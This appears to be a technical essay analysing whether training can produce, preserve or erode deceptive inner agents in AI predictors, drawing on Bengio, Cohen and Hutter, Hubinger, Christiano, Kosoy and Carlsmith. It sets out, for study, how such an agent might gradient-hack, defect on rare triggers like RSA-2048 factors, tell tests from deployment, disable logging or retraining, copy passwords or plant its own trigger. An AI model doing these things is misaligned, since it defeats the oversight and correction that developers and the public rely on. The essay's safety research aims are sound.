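The proposed Scientist AI assigns probabilities to statements in natural language. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset. The designers name a harmful event, *H*. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of *H* (the logarithm of the odds that it happens) compared with staying silent. If the rise reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if,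 despite the guardrail, its answers over the whole deployment would raise the log-odds of *H* under the honest posterior by more than a set amount. For the harms the designers have in mind, such a predictor must repeatedly underestimate the danger on exactly the queries that matter, while predicting well enough elsewhere to keep its loss low.

For the theorem, Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands by loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the parameters take random values, as they do before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. The probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor, at any step, is then at most

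*C* × *R*.

The dangerous share is at most *C* × *R* in every band, so the average over the bands is also at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) used Go to explain why *R* should be small. Suppose a player has to make about 100 moves, and each time only 1 possible move in 100 is good. A player choosing at random gets them all right with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Picking out a winning policy therefore takes about 664 bits, and Bengio proposes the number of bits needed as a measure of agency. The calculation gives every policy equal weight, treats the moves as independent, and assumes that one bad move loses the game.

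The 2026 paper gives a similar example about a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in total. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues present this as a heuristic to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

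The case for a small *C* is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance and formalise it using symmetry. If relabelling future events leaves the prior unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the released prediction. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry between up and down can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, since it would have to steer equally towards −5. It could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They leave open how much protection such symmetries give in general.

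Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Scientist AI* that a lasting goal requires many coordinated choices, which a randomly initialized network is unlikely to produce by chance. The difficulty is making sure that training doesn't add one.

An appendix to the formal paper splits the bound on the dangerous share within a band into four terms:

share ≤ exp(*K*_train + *K*_init + ln *M* − *d*Ψ)

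*M* is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. *d*Ψ measures how rare each pattern is if errors spread neutrally over a space of *d* dimensions. *K*_init accounts for random initialization favouring the dangerous patterns more than a neutral spread would, and *K*_train accounts for training moving towards them by accident, through gradients and other features available to the optimizer.

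In the simplest case, errors spread evenly over all directions. If there are a million directions and the harmful pattern uses 100 of them, those 100 receive on average one ten-thousandth of the squared error. The probability that they receive 1% or more is below about e^−18,000. That would leave a lot of room for the other three terms, but the figure depends entirely on the even spread.

### What the argument assumes

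The full case for safety needs much more than the theorem:

- The harm must require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes due to missing data, misuse by people, hostile queries, or several such predictors interacting.
- The honest posterior must be the only minimum of the training loss, and a correct model of the world must be among the hypotheses.
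- The honest posterior must itself be safe behind the guardrail. Many releases that each add a little risk could otherwise add up to a disaster.
- The prior and the data must be neutral, so that nobody has chosen them to make honest predictions harmful. The data must also separate factual claims from things people wrote.
- Training must use no signal from the consequences of predictions, real or anticipated, even when developers choose among saved versions of the predictor. It must also respect the symmetry condition, which Bengio and colleagues admit is difficult to certify from behaviour.
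- Queries about harm must carry a minimum weight in training.
- Dangerous predictors must be very rare in every loss band, and training must not enrich them much or reach predictors that random initialization could never produce.
- For the four-term bound, a harmful pattern must become exponentially rarer as the dimension grows, and training must favour one predictor over another within a band only through features visible to the optimizer.
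- The code around the predictor must make its own choices by explicit, audited criteria.

The inequality requires only that the enrichment condition hold for some finite *C*. The other assumptions either make *C* × *R* small or ensure that a small value means the system is safe. In practice, nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly.

Ordinary language models don't meet several of these conditions. Their training text doesn't mark which claims are facts, and post-training often rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. The Scientist AI predictor also would not start from a pretrained language model.

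### Many errors from one short program

Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. The dispute over short agent hypotheses leads to a more specific objection, which is that the count of dangerous predictors, 10^−20,000, is calculated as if each error were independent, when one short program could produce them all.

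By Bengio's count, winning 1,000 games of Go by luck would take about 664,000 bits. But a program that plays Go well has the same length however many games it wins. If it took 100,000 bits to write down, the count would overstate its rarity by about 564,000 bits, and by more with each additional game.

Similarly, a single rule that rates a certain kind of reply as safe could produce all 10,000 of the guardrail's errors. A good predictor already has to represent which replies are harmful, so the rule might need little more than a condition for when to apply. If that condition took 20 bits, as in the earlier example of inserted code, the treacherous version would start with about a millionth of the honest version's weight, a small fraction but far larger than 10^−20,000.

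In the four-term bound, the objection concerns *K*_init. The neutral spread is over predictors' outputs, but initialization draws parameters at random, and a simple rule may take up a far larger share of the parameter draws than of the possible outputs. Bengio and colleagues give one reason the term could be favourable, which is that a network whose first outputs are close to even odds starts far from confidently underrating harm. They give no numerical bound on *K*_init for a real network, and they warn that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors line up with directions in which the loss is nearly flat. A departure on a very rare trigger is such an error, because it hardly changes the loss.

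Their answer to worries about an inner agent is that harm requires the same structured pattern of errors, whatever their source. This seems too quick, because the pattern may be rare among all possible sets of outputs and still be common among networks that contain such an agent.

Their point about broad errors is stronger. A predictor that rates everything as safe gets the harm queries in training wrong, so its loss rises into a different band. Narrow rules remain possible because they err only on queries that training seldom or never includes. The minimum weight on harm queries helps less against these rules, because it applies to those queries as a group, and one narrow kind may still get almost no weight.

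Bengio and colleagues also plan to have the predictor support its answers with chains of explicit statements, and to train those statements to be consistent with one another. An agent inside the predictor would have to reveal itself in these explanations or keep up a coherent set of false probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it never puts into words.

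Rarity alone also gives less protection than one might expect from the huge exponents, because training is a search for rare networks. A Bayesian learner overcomes odds of 2^664 to 1 against a hypothesis once that hypothesis has predicted the training text better by a total of 460 nats, which is about 3 × 10^−10 nats per token over 1.4 trillion tokens. Comparing predictors within a single loss band rules out an advantage of this size only if the band is narrower than the advantage. A departing agent predicts worse than a faithful predictor on its trigger, so its advantage would have to come from the rest of the text. If planning made the agent a slightly better forecaster there, training would favour it for as long as the planning reduced loss by more than the departures increased it.

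## Whether gradient descent would remove an agent that never acts

An agent that never departs in training will last until its trigger appears only if training doesn't erode it first. Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) argue that training would erode the agent even if it behaved perfectly.

### A job that a constant could do

The argument has four steps:

1. A deceptive network predicts human behaviour well throughout training, so some part of it must compute what a human would do in the given context. Cohen and Hutter call this part the subimitator.
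2. The agent makes sure that the subimitator gets the right inputs, or that its result reaches the network's output, or both. Nothing else the agent does during training affects the output.
3. An agent that wants to survive training makes the same choice every time, which is to let the imitation through. "A rock could do that," they write. A fixed connection from the subimitator to the output would work just as well.
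4. Training should therefore replace the agent with a constant. The constant is simpler, and the freed parameters could do something useful, such as spotting exceptions to the subimitator's usual predictions.

Cohen and Hutter add that the agent can't protect itself by choosing its outputs carefully. Its only viable choice is to endorse the imitation, because not endorsing it brings a correction. The gradient has a separate component for every parameter, and they think it highly unlikely that this one choice would make the components for all the agent's parameters zero.

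The first step is true almost by definition. Whether gradient descent replaces the agent with a constant is an empirical question, and a small calculation suggests the pressure to do so could be weak. Suppose the agent sets an approval level *a* between 0 and 1, and the network's prediction is *a* times the subimitator's probabilities plus 1 − *a* times the probabilities the agent would prefer. Suppose also that the next token is equally likely to be either of two tokens, the agent would prefer to give them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999, and *a* is 0.999. Networks usually compute a number like *a* by passing an unrestricted score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The slope of the loss with respect to that score is about −0.001 when the first token comes next and about +0.001 when the second does. These nearly cancel, leaving an average slope of about −0.000001.

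So the slope on a single token isn't zero, as Cohen and Hutter say. But the steady push towards more approval is a thousand times weaker than the random pushes from individual tokens, and it shrinks with the square of 1 − *a*. It also only makes the agent approve more firmly and doesn't dismantle it. The random pushes may do more damage. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so even parameters with very small gradients can move a lot.

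### Parameters that do two jobs

The argument is easiest to follow when the agent and the subimitator are separate parts of the network. Cohen and Hutter say that they don't know what future networks will look like, and that they trust an argument more if it doesn't depend on a network's design. If a network reuses the same parameters at several points in its computation, the agent and the subimitator might overlap. The argument would still apply to any parameters that belong only to the agent.

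Cohen and Hutter offer an analogy for an agent that lies wholly inside the subimitator. If a network learns to name the subject of an image and the artist of an audio file, and the audio training then stops, its ability to name artists degrades as the shared parameters specialise in images. In the same way, parameters that both imitate humans and decide whether to imitate them should drift towards imitation alone, since a constant "yes" can replace the decision. Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive, but they think it casts grave doubt on the case for deceptive alignment.

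The analogy fits an ability that training no longer uses, but predicting what people write may keep using the machinery that an agent uses to plan. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues worry that gradient descent could easily repurpose this machinery.

Training doesn't exercise the connection between the planner and the network's own output. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes another argument, that a network able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends must contain that ability itself. Cohen and Hutter stress the connection to output in their reply. A planning routine, they say, takes in a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. If the plan is to order computer parts by email, it has no effect unless something sends the emails.

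If this reply is right, an agent is less likely to arise by accident, but erosion may also have only a small part to destroy. If forecasting keeps the planner working, erosion has to destroy the connection and the condition for using it, which together might be as short as the 20 bits of inserted code in the earlier example. The image-and-audio case doesn't show how fast something that small would decay. Experiments on forgetting can measure that rate for ordinary abilities.

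### Whether the agent would expect a deployment

Some agents would do work that a constant could not. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that very good prediction sometimes requires deciding where to direct attention, that these decisions need a goal, and that whatever pursues the goal might see that controlling the world would help achieve it. Cohen and Hutter respond by asking what such an agent would believe about its own actions.

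Cohen and Hutter compare two models the agent might use. In one, a choice sets a variable inside a computation that ends in a prediction. In the other, the choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, with any consequences that could follow. Both fit everything the agent has seen, because engineers build computers so that a computation doesn't affect the outside world before it finishes. The first model is much simpler, so the agent has little reason to take the second seriously. They grant that the predictor must understand Earth, including the computer it runs on. But to choose between actions, an agent needs to know what would have happened if the computer had done something else, which is different from knowing what it did.

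They make a similar point about deceptive alignment, which requires an agent that cares about what happens after training. As far as the agent can tell, its world might end when the current computation does. Training selects it only for accurate predictions, which never depend on anything that happens afterward. It also can't deduce from physics which part of the world counts as "itself". Existing planning programs have no belief about this and don't seem to need one.

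Learning about its own situation can still help a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues suggest it could help, for example, with modelling how people selected the training text, forecasting what AI companies will do, and recognising the predictor's own earlier outputs in the text. They think the incentive is weak in pretraining but expect it to be strong enough eventually. None of these uses requires the network to choose outputs for their effects on the world, so Cohen and Hutter's distinction still holds. It is less secure once post-training begins, because when a model acts through tools, its later inputs can show what its outputs changed.

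### Parameters that training doesn't touch

Gradient updates don't change a parameter that has no effect on any prediction in training, because the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter is exactly zero.

This can happen in a network built from rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose one such unit detects the trigger, and its input stays well below zero on all the training text. If the agent's plans reach the output only when multiplied by that unit's value, neither the detector nor the link to the planner gets any gradient. The agent with the approval level of 0.999, by contrast, still gets some. Many recent language models use smoother units, whose slopes become very small but usually don't reach zero, so gradients of exactly zero should be rarer in them.

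In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk, Hubinger noted that a fully cooperative agent's goal could still change through "regularization updates". The most common form of regularization is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each update. If the fraction is one in 100,000, a parameter that nothing else changes shrinks to half its size in about 69,000 updates. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens, at four million tokens per update, takes 350,000 updates, which would shrink the parameter to about 3% of its original size. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, which also slows the shrinkage in the common versions of weight decay, so more of the parameter would remain.

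Noise from the rest of the batch reaches a parameter through gradients, so it doesn't change a parameter whose gradient is zero on every training input. But the agent can break even if its own parameters don't change, because it depends on features that the rest of the network computes, and those keep changing. A detector tuned to the old features might stop detecting its trigger, or it might start responding to ordinary text, in which case updates can correct it.

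Gradient descent can't build a mechanism that never affects the loss, so an agent that never acts must have formed while its parts were doing something useful, or been present by chance when training started. Experiments with planted triggers don't show how such an agent could arise, because researchers build the behaviour on purpose and then test how long it persists.

### Gradient hacking

An agent might also try to steer its own updates. A footnote in the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization suggested that a deceptive agent could make itself more brittle to changes in its objective. For example, the network could check whether its objective is intact and fail badly if it isn't. Gradient descent estimates the effect of changing each parameter while the others stay fixed. With the check in place, any change to the objective would seem to raise the loss, so training would leave the objective unchanged.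 Hubinger later discussed the idea in a post called *Gradient hacking*.

An agent would find it hard to protect its objective with a check that makes the network fail if the objective drifts. If the failure sets in gradually, restoring the objective lowers the loss, but so does weakening the check, so updates will weaken it. If the failure sets in suddenly at some threshold, the gradient doesn't reflect it before that point, and an update can cross the threshold by accident. The network then fails, and the large loss produces strong gradients against the check. A cleverer agent might install two independent checks, either of which could cause the failure. Removing one would make no difference while the other remained, so neither would receive much gradient. But the agent would have to set its own parameters very precisely, and it normally has no way to read or change them.

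*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI company Conjecture, gives more general reasons for doubt. Gradient descent adjusts everything on the agent's path to the output at once, including its inputs, internal workings and outgoing connections. Low loss on earlier data points doesn't protect an agent that causes high loss later. Nor can an agent prevent changes to itself by arranging for them to raise the loss, because gradient descent follows only the immediate slope. It will make the change anyway and then optimize away the resulting loss.

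The post makes these claims about an idealised form of gradient descent and lists several ways real training differs. Developers cap very large gradients, which could slow the correction of an agent with very large parameters. They average gradients over a batch, so an agent might in theory balance harm on some examples against gains on others. An agent can also last for an entire training run if the loss around it is flat enough, though better optimizers would make this less likely. This last case seems most relevant to a predictor, because an agent in a flat region doesn't need to hack anything.

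So far the evidence comes mostly from failed attempts. The Conjecture post reports unsuccessful attempts to build toy gradient hackers by hand, but allows that the fault might be a lack of ingenuity. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long group discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* cites a method that directly optimizes a model's parameters to resist later fine-tuning. The protection still fails within several hundred steps, which is indirect evidence that gradient hacking is hard. *Scheming AIs* (2023) also describes gradient hacking as quite hard, and suggests testing for the ability by giving a model access to its own weights and telling it to modify them.

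Most of these arguments assume fixed training data. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* treats the loss as a function of the parameters, with the data built in. An agent in pretraining can't change that function. It can at most occupy a point where the gradient happens to favor it. An agent has more influence in reinforcement learning, because the model's outputs help determine what it trains on next. Fiora Starlight's *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) develops a claim by the online commentator Janus that Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus ended up better aligned than its training targets because it was a "friendly gradient hacker". Even if that's right, it concerns post-training and is little evidence about a network that only predicts fixed text.

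### Simplicity and the prediction goal

When two networks have the same loss, other tendencies of the training process determine which one it finds. Machine learning researchers call these tendencies inductive biases, and Hubinger argued in his 2022 talk that they favour deceptive models by default.

He divided a capable model into a picture of the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and an objective. Every model that does well needs much the same picture and procedure, so models differ in complexity mainly in their objectives. An aligned model has to store the training objective, or at least a reliable pointer to it, whereas a deceptive model can store any simple long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and work out the training objective at run time. If the training objective is complicated, the deceptive model is simpler. There are also far more deceptive models, because almost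 any long-term goal will do.

Robert Kirk objected in the comments that a deceptive model can't plan to satisfy the training objective unless its picture of the world already contains that objective and some way to refer to it. An aligned model could use the same reference as its goal and be about as simple. This objection removes most of the deceptive model's supposed advantage in simplicity. Kirk also doubted that turning a short-term goal into a long-term one is a small change.

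Hubinger conceded that deceptive models are slower, because each time they run they have to reason from their own goal to the conclusion that they should play along. An aligned model skips those steps. This is close to Cohen and Hutter's point about the rock. Hubinger didn't expect the speed difference to help much, because in a translation experiment the smallest models that could fit the training data generalised worst, which suggested to him that developers would move away from favouring fast computation. But the experiment varied model size, and it doesn't show that training leaves useless steps in place.

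These biases might remove an agent that appears halfway through training if every run ends at roughly the same simple solution, but the agent may survive if chance events early in training shape the final network. Hubinger cited evidence for both possibilities. Copies of one language model fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised very differently, which suggests that the course of training matters. Networks learning arithmetic, however, eventually settled on an exact algorithm after a long period of poor performance. He leaned slightly towards the view that the course of training matters little.

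His argument for deception depends on the training objective being complicated, but Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that the prediction objective isn't. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world, which a deceptive model must also do. Given a good world model, specifying "minimise the log loss" adds almost no complexity, whereas specifying "satisfy human preferences" adds a lot. They concluded that, among approaches that might be both safe and competitive, predictors present the easiest inner alignment problem they knew of.

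One complication is that a predictor also needs a rule for which text to expect from a given state of the world, which Hubinger and colleagues call its camera. An example is "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". The camera has to cover cases that the training data doesn't settle, such as a future in which no human collects the text. The simplest camera may be one that considers every process that could have produced the input, including simulations, which brings back the simulated beings of the universal prior. A camera that excludes simulations is more complex, and "do whatever gains the most power" might be a shorter description of a model that behaves equally well in training. But a paperclip maximiser also needs a camera, to count paperclips, so the comparison depends on which camera is simpler. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting training data as straightforwardly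 as possible.

They also point out that pretraining doesn't directly reward caring about the future, so gradient descent would need an extra step to produce a long-term goal. This protection weakens if reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The network then has to match a particular target, such as a helpful assistant, which may be much more complicated to specify than prediction. Training may also make direct use of the network's ability to plan.

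Hubinger and a critic later disputed how confident he had been in all this. In the comments on his 2022 talk, he gave a 30% chance of deceptively aligned language models if GPT-style language modelling was the first path to transformative AI, and 70% if developers kept scaling it up indefinitely. In a later online exchange, he said he had thought that pretraining, or pretraining with light post-training, was only about 1% likely to produce a coherent deceptive agent, and cited the 2023 work. The critic replied that the work gave reasons for a lower probability but nothing like 1%, and pointed to the earlier 30%. Hubinger answered that the 30% had included cases with more training on top, and he raised the 1% to about 5%.

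The critic also rejected the simplicity argument, asking why "the data was scraped in exactly this way" should be simpler than "the episodes were rated in exactly this way". The critic was more convinced by the weaker incentives for situational awareness and long-term goals, but still put the chance of deceptive alignment at perhaps 5% if pretraining alone produced systems that could replace all human experts. The critic's reason was that such systems would probably do a lot of reasoning that nobody could see.

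## When one rare departure is enough

If an inner agent survives training, the predictive loss limits how often it departs from accurate prediction. That limit is less useful the more harm a single departure can do.

In 2021, Christiano divided the alignment problem into low-stakes and high-stakes settings. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines a high-stakes setting as one where catastrophic outcomes are possible, so developers have to avoid the worst failures as well as do well on average. The stakes depend on where a model is used, so the same network could be low-stakes behind a slow approval process and high-stakes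 with control of a power grid.

### When retraining is enough

The hypothetical agent that praises one company in every document dated after its training text has a trigger that is common once the model is in use. If developers train the network each night on the day's documents, the updates have plenty of errors to correct, and the distribution shift results in perhaps a few days of slanted reviews.

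Christiano's formal version has three quantities. *T* is the number of decisions the system makes, ρ is the most that any one decision can change the expected value of the outcome if all later decisions are good, and *k* is the delay, counted in decisions, before training catches up. The aim is for the system's total result to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than about

ρ*k*√*T*.

If developers retrain a model every night, one can treat each day's output as one decision, so *k* is 1. The shortfall over a year is then at most about 19 times the worst damage that one day's output can do. Over a century the limit is about 191 times that damage, which is much smaller relative to the number of days.

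Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice and considers the experiments so far consistent with that. The bound also needs a good training signal. A predictor gets one by comparing its predictions with the text that follows, but when the model writes a passage itself, there is no such text to compare it with.

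Low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Even there, things could get steadily worse if people can't understand what their AI systems are doing.

### Where the reasoning stops

The bound assumes that *k* stays fixed. A departure that shuts down the retraining makes *k* infinite, and nothing corrects the departures that follow. Christiano described this as the harder problem, where the inputs change and the model fails by dismantling the mechanism that was supposed to fix it.

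The size of ρ matters even with the retraining intact, because a bound that allows nineteen bad days is useless if one of them could be fatal.

Christiano had already proposed a model of the high-stakes case in 2016, called learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe here is an event so bad that people won't accept it even once. An agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. An oracle can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, including invented ones, so training can start before the agent acts in the real world. There is no time to consult the oracle during a real episode, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as total failure. The two measures of performance are the probability of catastrophic failure and the reward the agent earns if no catastrophe happens.

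The oracle has to judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcome, because some environments produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does, and no agent could pass if only the outcome counted. A person can act as the oracle for a weak system, but a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless, so Christiano wanted a judge more competent than the system being trained.

If developers had unlimited use of the oracle, then before each episode they could run the agent in every possible environment, train it on any catastrophic transcript with a reward of −1, and repeat until they found none. Nobody can carry out that search, because the number of environments grows exponentially. Adversarial training instead uses a second system to look for bad inputs.

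Log loss has no equivalent of the oracle. A departure that adds 6.2 nats to the loss in a restaurant review adds the same amount in the control script of a chemical plant.

### One in a billion

If a model departs in one conversation in a billion and holds a billion conversations a day, it departs once a day on average. If the departures are independent, the chance of at least one is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week. To keep the chance below 1% over a year, the rate would have to be under one in 36 trillion conversations.

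A given rate produces even more departures when it is measured per token. If a conversation contains a thousand tokens, a departure that occurs once in a billion tokens occurs in one conversation in a million, which is a thousand times a day at a billion conversations a day.

Under the same assumptions, a billion conversations a day of a thousand tokens each come to a trillion tokens, not far short of Chinchilla's whole training run. A trigger that appeared ten times in that run, and was equally common in use, would appear about seven times a day. So an input can be rare enough to provide very little training signal and still appear every day in use.

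These figures assume that departures happen at random. If an agent chooses when to depart, the frequency of its departures is a poor guide to the harm. Suppose that the worst possible output does one unit of damage in all but one of a billion conversations, and a billion units in the remaining one. A single departure at random does about two units of damage on average, while a single departure by an agent that recognises the important conversation does a billion. Both have the same frequency, and they add the same amount to the loss if the suppressed tokens had the same probabilities.

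Dividing a big task into small decisions and putting each to a vote also does little to help. Three models that err independently 1% of the time will produce a wrong majority about 0.03% of the time. If all three contain the same agent with the same trigger, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, on exactly the occasions that suit the agent. A critic of Christiano's approach similarly argued that errors in an AI's picture of the world are more likely to be correlated than independent.

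An agent has to recognise a good opportunity from the text in front of it, and it may choose badly. If it departs early in the wrong place, developers can find and correct the departure. If it waits for a perfect opportunity, they may replace the model first. The billion-unit case is therefore an upper limit, and how close an agent comes to it depends on how well it chooses.

### Testing in synthetic worlds

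Kosoy argued that developers can make rare failures unlikely in use without finding every one. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, she proposed training a predictor entirely in synthetic environments, generated for instance by short random programs with limited computing power. The predictor would learn when to predict and when to ask the user. Its mistakes there would do no harm, because the environments aren't real and reveal almost nothing about the real world.

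If the deployment lasts for a time *t*, testing the predictor for time *t* in each of *n* environments reduces the probability of failure to roughly 1/*n*. A predictor that passes every test probably fails too rarely to be likely to fail in deployment. If it fails in a run of length *t* with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* tests and then fails in deployment is *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*, which is never more than about 0.37/*n*. For a thousand tests, that is about 1 in 2,700. This holds even for failures with rare triggers, because each test is as long as the deployment and gives a rare trigger the same chance to appear.

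Testing a year's deployment a thousand times, at a billion conversations a day, would take 365 trillion conversations. Kosoy conceded that this was prohibitive but pointed out that, unlike an exhaustive search, it wasn't exponentially so.

Hubinger accepted that this might deal with a model that departs at random, but he objected that it doesn't deal with one that departs only under some condition. The calculation uses the same *p* for the tests and for deployment. A model that can tell them apart may fail with probability 0 in the tests and 1 in deployment, in which case any number of clean tests is no evidence that it will behave in deployment.

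The standard example, from Christiano, is a hypothetical model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048 and then defects. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but its testers can't produce the input that triggers the defection because they can't factor the number. Christiano called the example silly, but he has also said that the difficulty of guaranteeing good behaviour in the worst case is one of the most likely reasons alignment might prove impossible for systems built with present methods.

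Hubinger thought a useful model would have plenty of less exotic clues. It could use internet text to work out the year, whether anyone had factored RSA-2048, how strong the mechanisms keeping it in check were, and whether other models were defecting. Kosoy replied that her predictor would see no such text. If the real world is effectively another draw from the distribution that generated the tests, the predictor cannot distinguish it from a test.

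That "if" is the realizability assumption again in Bayesian form. Hubinger agreed that this was the difficulty and seriously questioned whether the assumption could hold in practice. He expected a model trained only on random programs to be far less useful than one trained on real data, and thought later training on real data would override any good tendencies the synthetic training had produced. Kosoy answered that the synthetic training could make a model better at learning from little data, which current networks do poorly.

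Kosoy also argued that a safe predictor shouldn't be harder to find than a treacherous one. A treacherous predictor contains the information that its crucial prediction is false, so a learning algorithm powerful enough to produce it should also be able to produce one that uses this information to abstain. Hubinger doubted this, for the same reasons of simplicity that he later gave in his 2022 talk. Kosoy said that her reward for safe prediction wasn't complicated at all.

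Her calculation seems sound for the predictor she describes, but it gives little assurance about a language model, whose training data includes a great deal about the world and about how language models are tested.

Synthetic tests also have to be safe to fail. *Online Learning 2*, which describes an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, lets a learner make catastrophic choices in an exploration phase because they happen only in simulation or on paper. It concedes that the method no longer works if the system can escape the simulation, in which case a failure during testing is a real one.

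### What one output can do

Suppose a farmer asks for the chance of frost, and an inner agent gives 5% when the best prediction is 60%. The farmer may lose a crop, but he can look at other forecasts, and he will know by morning that this one was wrong. The forecast can cause harm only through what he decides to do, and he can doubt it. A forecast can do far more damage when someone has to act on it within minutes and has no second source, as an officer watching for missiles might.

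If a computer runs the model's code automatically, nobody has a chance to question it before it takes effect. The departure can be one token long, such as a wrong account number in a payment script. Tests and human review restore some time to catch the error, but they are less effective against an agent than against ordinary bugs, because the agent can pick an error that the tests don't cover.

An agent with tools sees the results of its actions and acts again. In its first departure, it might copy a password, turn off a log or stop the next round of retraining, each of which would make later departures easier. It could also write its own trigger into a file that it will read the next day. The frequency of the trigger would then no longer depend on the outside world, so estimates based on past text would not apply.

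The huge exponents in the rarity argument for the Scientist AI come from harms that need thousands of coordinated errors. That is reasonable for a system that only answers questions behind a guardrail. But if one error can give an agent the access it needs for the rest, far fewer errors have to get past the guardrail.

### Dangerous inputs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed at rogue behaviour, such as escaping human control, if it tried. Developers who rely on the AI's motives for safety need it to choose not to go rogue in these situations. They can't test this directly, because the test would give the AI a real chance to succeed. They have to train and test on safe inputs and hope that the good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones, and they can't try again after a disaster. Carlsmith calls this "generalization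 without room for mistakes".

Fewer inputs are safe as the AI becomes more capable. If a system is good enough at manipulation, almost any long conversation with a person might be dangerous. If it is good enough at hacking, running it on a computer with ordinary security might be dangerous too. Some inputs would be safe to test but are unavailable, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer or factored RSA-2048. Each new set of dangerous inputs also brings a new risk of failure, although success on the first set is some evidence about the next.

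Carlsmith doesn't consider the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. An AI needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on all conceivable ones. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he adds that the AI needs a firm disposition to reject rogue options, which could rest on quite alien concepts, but needn't share humans' long-run goals. Developers can also study an AI on a vast range of safe inputs, far more thoroughly than anyone can study a person, though the results would be much harder to trust if the AI were hiding its intentions.

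Developers can safely train a predictor on text that describes a dangerous situation in full detail, because during pretraining its outputs are used only to calculate the loss. If a real opportunity is later described in similar words, training will already have penalised departures on inputs like it. The agent would have to distinguish the real case from the description, which is harder than recognising an opportunity. But this protects only against departures from the text, and in many stories about an AI with a chance to escape, the AI escapes.

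## Per-token prediction loss compared with sparse reward

Log loss on a huge body of text shapes a model only during pretraining. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole answer, and a program, a person or another model then scores it. Under reinforcement learning, an inner agent has to score well, which can be a much looser requirement than predicting well.

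### The two gradients

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses in nearly the same form. For a single passage or answer, they come to

prediction loss = −Σ ln *p*(token in the training text)

policy-gradient loss = −*A* × Σ ln *p*(token the model wrote)

where both sums run over the tokens. Policy gradients are the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. *A* is the advantage, which compares the reward for this answer with the rewards for the model's other answers to the same question.

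The slopes show what each loss can correct. Take a single token, and let *p*_v be the probability that the model gives to candidate *v*. If *v* really follows with probability *p**_v in the training text, the average slope of the prediction loss with respect to the score of *v* is

*p*_v − *p**_v.

This is zero for every candidate only when all the probabilities match the text. For the policy gradient, the average slope is

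−*p*_v (*r*_v − *r̄*)

where *r*_v is the average reward after the model writes *v*, and *r̄* is the average over everything it might write. If every candidate leads to the same reward, the slope is zero for all of them, whatever their probabilities.

The factor *p*_v makes a large difference when an agent suppresses the right token. In the earlier case, where a departure cuts that token's probability to 0.001, the slope of the prediction loss was −0.999. If only that token earns a reward of 1, the average policy-gradient slope is about −0.001. The model writes the right token once in a thousand attempts on average, and when every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

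### Information in a 1,000-token answer

A model trained to predict a 1,000-token worked solution to a maths problem gets one correction for each token, and each correction adjusts the probabilities of every token in the model's vocabulary.

In reinforcement learning, the model might write 32 solutions, and a program checks the final number in each. If 8 are right, the average reward is 0.25. A simple version of the advantage subtracts this average from each reward, which gives 0.75 for each right solution and −0.25 for each wrong one. All 1,000 tokens in a right solution get the same factor of 0.75, including those in a false start.

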